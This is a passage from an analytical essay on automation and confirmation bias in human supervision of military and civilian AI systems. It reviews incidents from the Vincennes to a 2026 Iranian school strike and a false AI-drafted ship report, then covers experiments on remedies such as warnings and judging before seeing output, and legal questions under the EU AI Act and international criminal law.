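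The contrary evidence may also have been hard to see. The altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. Later analysts have offered an explanation that does not require distortion. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so a sailor who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's falling altitude.

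This would still not explain the mistaken report of a military code, and at least one officer had warned that the aircraft might be commercial. Confirmation bias therefore remains a plausible part of the explanation, but it is less certain to be the whole explanation than the phrase "preconceived scenario" suggests.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. The US military had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. It followed the car for about eight hours before the strike. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and journalists later established that he had been loading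 containers of water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. Video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought viewers would easily have missed the child unless they were looking for one.

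People made every important judgment in this case. The drone carried the camera and the missile, but no software labelled the car or recommended the strike. The case therefore shows how closely a failure without an autonomous system can resemble a failure with one. The crew had a hypothesis from a source they trusted, read hours of ambiguous observations as support for it, and did not see a piece of contrary evidence in time. If a machine had flagged the Corolla that morning, commentators would probably have called the same sequence automation bias.

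### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites several reports that put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

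By 26 November, the Pentagon had released nothing from its own investigation of the Iran school strike. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that staff had orders to hold the nearly finished document until after the elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

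The available accounts of the causes therefore come from unnamed officials. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records, which did not show that the site had become a school. Officials involved in the unreleased review later told Bloomberg that old satellite imagery, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI had also contributed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) presents the AI system as the cause in its headline, but the article lists reliance on Palantir's system as only one of several factors.

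Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. These positions are compatible with the officials' account, because software that correctly processes an outdated record will produce a wrong target, and people can rely too heavily on software that works as designed.

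Whether anyone was biased depends on whether a human verified the target, which lawmakers have asked and the Pentagon has not answered. If analysts checked the target against the same outdated records, the check would have confirmed the error. The analysts would have taken some care but overestimated how independent their check was. If nobody checked and better information was available, this would be the weak form of automation bias. If somebody saw evidence of a school and approved the target anyway, the error would be more serious.

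Better information appears to have been available. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, describes a missed note that one of the targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

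The pace of targeting may have mattered more than anyone's opinion of the software. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although analysts could have reviewed many of them before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven had earlier needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. Questioning targets was presumably not the job of most of those two thousand, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice that a building has a playground.

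The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. For Minab, they would have needed to see how old the underlying record was. An analyst who saw only coordinates and a target category would have had no more reason to question this target than hundreds of others.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

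In the spring of 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false, citing four people familiar with the episode (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Schuler (2026) summarises the story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

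An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Military aircraft had taken off, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

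This account has been reported but not officially confirmed, since neither the Pentagon nor the Special Operations Command's Pacific branch replied to CNN. CNN has not said what the ship was carrying or what the analyst had thought of the chatbot. Nothing public shows whether the analyst skipped a check or made one and misread it.

According to Schuler, the report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work to the people who received it. If they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they believed the report because they trusted the usual procedure, in which a trained analyst compares the sources, and not because they trusted AI. The second use of AI made it look as if an analyst had followed that procedure. In that case, a measure of how much these readers trusted AI could not have predicted their willingness to accept its error.

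The officials who stopped the operation went back to evidence that did not depend on the conclusion, as supervisors should. The sources quoted do not explain what prompted them. It could have been routine procedure, a suspicious detail or alarm at the thought of boarding a Chinese ship, and each would suggest something different about when people check.

### Why incidents cannot isolate either bias

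Inquiries begin with an error, and that alone can make sensible decisions look biased. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, half of them hostile, an unbiased supervisor who weighed both errors equally sided with the system over the transponder in 40 cases where the system was wrong, and shot down an airliner in 20 of them. In all 20, investigators would find a civil code on the screen and a supervisor who had kept the hostile label anyway, and could mistake this for bias. The 190 conflicts in which the system was right would never have led to an inquiry.

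Investigators also know that the aircraft was an airliner, so a civil transponder code looks like stronger evidence to them than it did to operators watching an unidentified track. Inquiries seldom estimate how often such codes were wrong in that place at that time.

Investigators also cannot recover what the supervisor believed beforehand. Memory can be wrong even when no one faces an inquiry, as it was for the airline pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire. In wartime, the supervisor's expectations and trust in the equipment also tend to favor the same conclusion. The crews of the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg expected attacks, and their equipment seemed to show attacks. If it had shown friendly aircraft, the crews' responses might have revealed whether they relied more on their expectations or their equipment, but there would probably have been no incident to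 investigate.

The Navy could, however, turn a recorded incident into an experiment. Aegis preserved what the Vincennes's equipment had detected, so the Navy could replay such a recording to new crews who did not recognise it. Half of them would see the symbol for an aircraft assumed to be hostile, and half would see an unlabelled track. Within each half, some would first hear a warning about enemy fighters. All would report, at intervals, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. If crews misread the altitude just as often without the symbol or the warning, the display would be the most likely cause. Errors mainly after the warning would support Fogarty's explanation, and errors mainly with the symbol would support Singer's.

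## What reduces the combined bias

The right remedy depends on what causes supervisors' errors. If supervisors overestimate the system, an organisation could warn them or let them see it fail. If they adopt its output before thinking, or neglect the evidence against it, the organisation could change the order in which they see the output and the evidence, or hold them accountable for their checks. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, mostly on simple tasks.

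Tests of a remedy also need to measure its effect when the system is right. Suppose a warning leads supervisors to catch half of the errors they would otherwise have missed, but also to reject one in ten correct outputs. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs include 50 errors and 950 correct outputs. The warning would prevent at most 25 mistakes and cause 95.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

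The simplest way to change people's beliefs about a system's accuracy is to tell them about its errors. Vicente and Matute (2026) tried this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A fictitious AI labelled the first 60 samples, and participants classified another 25 without it. The AI mislabelled ten of the 60, and all ten had the same 60–40 split between the two colours.

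In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the others read neither. The later experiments had 198 and 243 online participants, and the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

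| Experiment and message | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | 13% | 19% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy rate. However, the groups that read these two messages did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did better than the uninformed group, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

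The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, which was meant to replicate it. Across both experiments, the error rate was about 24 per cent with the warning and 32 per cent without it. Another group in the third experiment read the warning but never saw the AI's labels, and misclassified only 4 per cent of the same samples. The warning therefore prevented, at best, a modest share of the errors caused by the wrong labels.

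Vicente and Matute's third experiment provides weak evidence that a warning protected people once the AI was off. Unwarned participants continued to make significantly more errors than the group that had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute argue that this shows protection, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The warnings seem to have had little effect on how accurate participants believed the AI to be. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of both AI-assisted groups said they had noticed errors, and both groups put the AI's error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17. In the first experiment, the uninformed students gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups but followed the AI's mistakes most often. Participants who followed more of the mistakes rated the AI as more accurate (a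 correlation of 0.37 in the third experiment), but this may be because they hadn't noticed that the labels they followed were wrong.

Overestimating the AI cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who is right 96 per cent of the time alone and thinks the AI is right 80 per cent of the time should, by the benchmark formula, expect the AI to be right in only 14 per cent of their disagreements. These participants had good reason to overrule it, provided they looked at the sample properly and knew how good they were at the task. Many may not have looked properly because they wanted to save effort.

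The warning did little harm when the AI was right. In the third experiment, the AI correctly labelled samples with the opposite 40–60 split. Warned participants misclassified 5 per cent of these, unwarned participants 3 per cent, and people without the AI 13 per cent. The other samples were so easy that nearly everyone got them right with or without help, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much harm a warning does in work where people need the system.

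### Letting supervisors see the system fail

People may learn more from seeing a failure than from reading about one. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail once made far fewer errors later. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises other process-control experiments in which people who had experienced failures in training relied on the system less afterwards.

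The benefit of experiencing failures in training seems to depend on the kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, and the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the plant more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made no fewer commission errors.

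Bahner and colleagues had so few participants that they could easily have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. But seeing a wrong diagnosis did reduce commission errors in the life-support experiment, so people may learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. If so, a drill in which the warship's system misses an attacker would do little to prepare the crew for an airliner that it labels hostile.

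*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The life-support results are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the 44 people who had seen an early failure still followed the last wrong diagnosis. Algorithm aversion is also a risk, which Vicente and Matute note can follow an early bad impression.

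After training, a supervisor may go months without learning of an error. Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming errors into working systems and pointing them out when users miss them. This would supply the feedback that real work often lacks, but it could also distort supervisors' beliefs about the system's accuracy. For example, adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 outputs that already contain 50 real ones raises the apparent error rate from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Supervisors would need to know afterwards which errors were planted, and on a warship someone would have to cancel a planted false track before anyone fired at it.

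### Judging the case before seeing the output

Supervisors who record their own judgment before seeing the system's output can avoid taking it as their starting hypothesis. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and asks officials to confirm or modify the rating. According to research they cite, officials disagree with its rating only 3.2 per cent of the time, although 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

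In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating contradicted the statements only in the last case. One group saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. Both groups could choose "high", "medium" or "low".

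| | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment right | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong: right when confirming or modifying the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI wrong: adopted its rating | 15 of 76 | 10 of 74 |
| AI right: own judgment right in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who judged first made much better initial judgments when the AI was wrong, but lost most of that advantage after seeing its rating. The remaining gap, between 43.2 and 34.2 per cent, could be due to chance. The last row compares judgments made with and without the AI's help, so it shows how much correct ratings helped, but not whether people who judged first would have ended up worse off after seeing them.

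Few people adopted the wrong rating, but many chose "medium" (32 of the 74 who judged first and 35 of the 76 who did not). Agudo and colleagues count these answers as inaccurate, which makes the wrong rating look more damaging than it was. Becoming less certain is reasonable when a source that has been right twice gives a conflicting rating, and in a real review a "medium" might prompt somebody to look again.

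The follow-up experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which had wrong AI ratings. Participants now gave their judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, those who judged before seeing the rating gave an average of 18.1, and those who saw it first gave 28.2. When the evidence pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8, respectively. Seeing a wrong rating first moved the average judgment about ten points towards it, but the averages stayed on the side of the scale that matched the evidence.

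Again, the advantage did not last. When both groups could see the wrong ratings, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. When the AI was right, the groups' own judgments differed by no more than 3.5 points, so doing without its help at first did little harm.

Agudo and colleagues describe two experiments with better results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. People who made predictions both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of food choices, people who decided before seeing an AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

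Supervisors who judge first may also defend that judgment. A supervisor who has recorded "civil" may hear a garbled radio reply as an airliner's and look for faults in the system's "hostile" label. Whether this does harm depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. In the earlier example, where the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent, the supervisor is right in only 40 of their 230 disagreements. If commitment to a first answer leads the supervisor to keep it in 30 per cent of disagreements, instead of always following the system, the supervisor keeps 12 right judgments and 57 wrong ones. If the system is right only 70 per cent of the time, a supervisor who keeps the first answer equally often keeps 72 right judgments and 42 wrong ones.

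People vary in how firmly they defend a first answer. In the drone experiment, participants judged first but still reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed. The students matching rotated objects kept more than a third of their wrong choices after the AI correctly marked them as wrong.

Recording a first judgment can also reveal disagreements that a supervisor who starts from the label might never notice. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a third party settles any conflict. In the example with the 95 per cent system, the third party would see 40 of the system's 50 errors, but not the ten false confirmations. The procedure would also take time that a warship's crew may not have, although analysts who prepare targets days in advance might.

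### Reading the case for each answer

Another remedy aims to change how people weigh evidence by making them consider that the output might be wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested it in a different experiment from the one where freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online. They asked each of 192 people four difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants stated a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and then revised their answer. Before the discussion, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Each person's four questions included exactly three that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

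People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's original answer. They multiplied their odds on it by about 2.9 (a rise of 1.07 in log odds), while the others multiplied theirs by about 5 (a rise of 1.60). Someone who starts undecided and knows only that the model is right three times in four should multiply the odds by three. On average, those who read the arguments moved about as far as the model's record justified, and the others moved too far.

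However, the arguments did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The model wrote one for each side regardless of the truth, so together they tend to move a reader towards even odds. That helps on the one question the model got wrong and hurts on the three it got right. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong. Over all questions, they got 73 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for those who did not, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Accepting all the model's original answers would have given 75 per cent.

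People with the arguments also gave worse probabilities. Their Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people without the arguments (lower is better). Since people with the arguments were right at least as often, they must have been less sure of their right answers, surer of their wrong ones, or both. Exploratory measures of calibration showed no difference between the groups.

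The model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions. People still reached the right answer on 72 of them, and Recchia and colleagues also read those conversations. In 20, the model this time gave the correct answer, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or both. Those 40 show real supervision, but some of it depended on inconsistencies that a better model might not show.

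A designer could adapt the idea for the warship by listing the observations for and against "hostile" next to the label, along with how reliable each one is. If one side had more or stronger evidence, the list would show it, unlike arguments written on request.

### Making people check and answer for their decisions

Employers often tell supervisors that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether such an instruction makes people check more. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A supposedly AI-driven dashboard scored the applicants. For each job, it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

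All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that such systems make errors and that verifying the scores was essential. Another read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the scores, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
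|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People told they were responsible felt more responsible but did not check significantly more. Those warned of errors opened more of the detailed pages for the first job. For the second job, they checked significantly more only in the transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, which could not reveal the dashboard's mistakes. Neither instruction significantly improved the choices, although everyone did so well that there was little room for improvement.

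The warned group nevertheless rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic instructions did. Similarly, the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. A warning that makes supervisors check more, without helping them choose what to check, may give them unjustified confidence.

Kupfer and colleagues also compared a single matching score with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. They recommend the separate ratings to reduce automation bias, but these did not significantly improve participants' choices or increase the number of profiles they opened.

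Earlier evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in flight simulations that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues had earlier tried to make airline pilots feel more accountable, with no significant effect. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people did better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. This distinction does not explain their own finding well, because the responsible group expected questions about their reasoning. A better explanation, which they also offer, is that everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to judge them.

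Adding a second person does not guarantee less bias either. In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

An organisation could go further and require a check, but it matters which decision takes the extra effort. Online workers who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected an AI's figure accepted more wrong figures, so a form required only when supervisors override the system is likely to encourage acceptance. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, mentions the opposite arrangement, in which military operators must explain why they approved a machine's target or chose not to veto it.

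Written explanations can also be unreliable because they depend on memory. Airline pilots who had shut down an engine because of a false alarm "remembered" signs of fire that had never appeared, and would have reported them in good faith. Forcing people to open a display would not have helped the life-support participants who opened every necessary reading but failed to take it in. It might be better to make supervisors enter the reading. A supervisor who has to type "climbing" and the transponder code before the label appears has at least read them, and the record does not depend on memory. An experiment could compare this with a tick box, measuring the errors caught and the time added.

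### Whether awareness is enough

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the mildest of these remedies. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Under paragraph 4(b), providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other.

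The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The nearest equivalent for these is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias.

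Whether awareness works depends on what people are made aware of. The warnings in the experiments by Vicente and Matute and by Kupfer and colleagues concerned the AI's errors, whereas Article 14 concerns the overseer's own tendency to over-rely. In the closest test of the Act's approach, the flight simulation with crews, participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the automation did better than those who were only told to verify it. This is encouraging, but it is one experiment. People given the general warning about AI errors still misclassified about a quarter of the critical samples, which people without the AI nearly always got right. A notice on the screen would probably help a little but leave most of the problem in place.

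Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat a notice as sufficient. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that make bias less likely. But a provider controls only the interface and the instructions. Overseers' workload, fatigue and training depend on the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint competent, trained overseers, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could interpret the article as including a duty to reduce that bias.

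Proving a violation would be hard. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, one wrong decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, and people often disagree about what the right decision was, such as whether a shortlist was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, for example to see whether an overseer approved cases too quickly to have read them. But no one can tell from a log of clicks whether an overseer took in what they opened.

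The duty also mentions only relying too much on the system, not relying on it too little, so a provider could try to comply by making overseers suspicious of everything. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this risk, but suggest that some extra human error may be legally preferable to letting machines decide. The people harmed would include patients and applicants whom an overseer turned down by overriding the system's correct advice.

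### Criminal responsibility for believing a machine

Automation bias may protect a supervisor from conviction for a war crime. Coco imagines an armed drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. The operator approves the attack, or could stop it but does not. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker knew that the targets were civilians and meant to attack them. An operator who believed the drone's identification did not know that the car was civilian and did not mean to attack civilians.

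Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Under the Statute, the mistake must be honest but does not have to be reasonable, so the defence is stronger the more completely the operator trusted the machine. However, judges may take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign of dishonesty.

Coco considers several ways to close this gap. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge when an operator avoids information that would cast doubt on the machine, but such an operator might still not have intended to attack civilians. Prosecuting the commander does not solve this, because command responsibility normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Other courts have set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which covers an operator who foresaw that the target might be civilian and went ahead, but not one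 who never thought of the possibility. Negligence could cover both operators, because it depends on whether the operator took a risk that a reasonable person would have recognised and avoided.

A legal standard of recklessness could perversely treat supervisors who check the evidence more harshly than those who do not. A supervisor who reads the civil code and correctly concludes that the aircraft is hostile with a probability of 0.83 has foreseen a 17 per cent chance of killing airline passengers. If that supervisor fires, a prosecutor could argue that they knowingly accepted the risk, whereas a supervisor who never opened the transponder display can say that no doubt crossed their mind. Training about automation bias would reduce this difference even if it did not change anyone's behaviour, because a trained operator could not easily claim never to have considered that the machine might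 be wrong.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making negligence sufficient for a conviction, or even requiring no guilty state of mind at all, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. One reason is that the prospect of punishment might make operators more careful, though Coco acknowledges that the evidence for this is disputed. Punishment is also unlikely to deter someone who sincerely believes they have checked, as several of the life-support participants apparently did.

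Under a negligence offence of this kind, an operator could be tried for a war crime for shooting down an airliner but not for letting an attacker through. Operators would therefore have a personal reason to hold fire even when an attack was likely enough that their commander would want them to shoot. People who think commanders value passengers' lives too little may see that as an advantage, but the ship's crew would bear the added risk.
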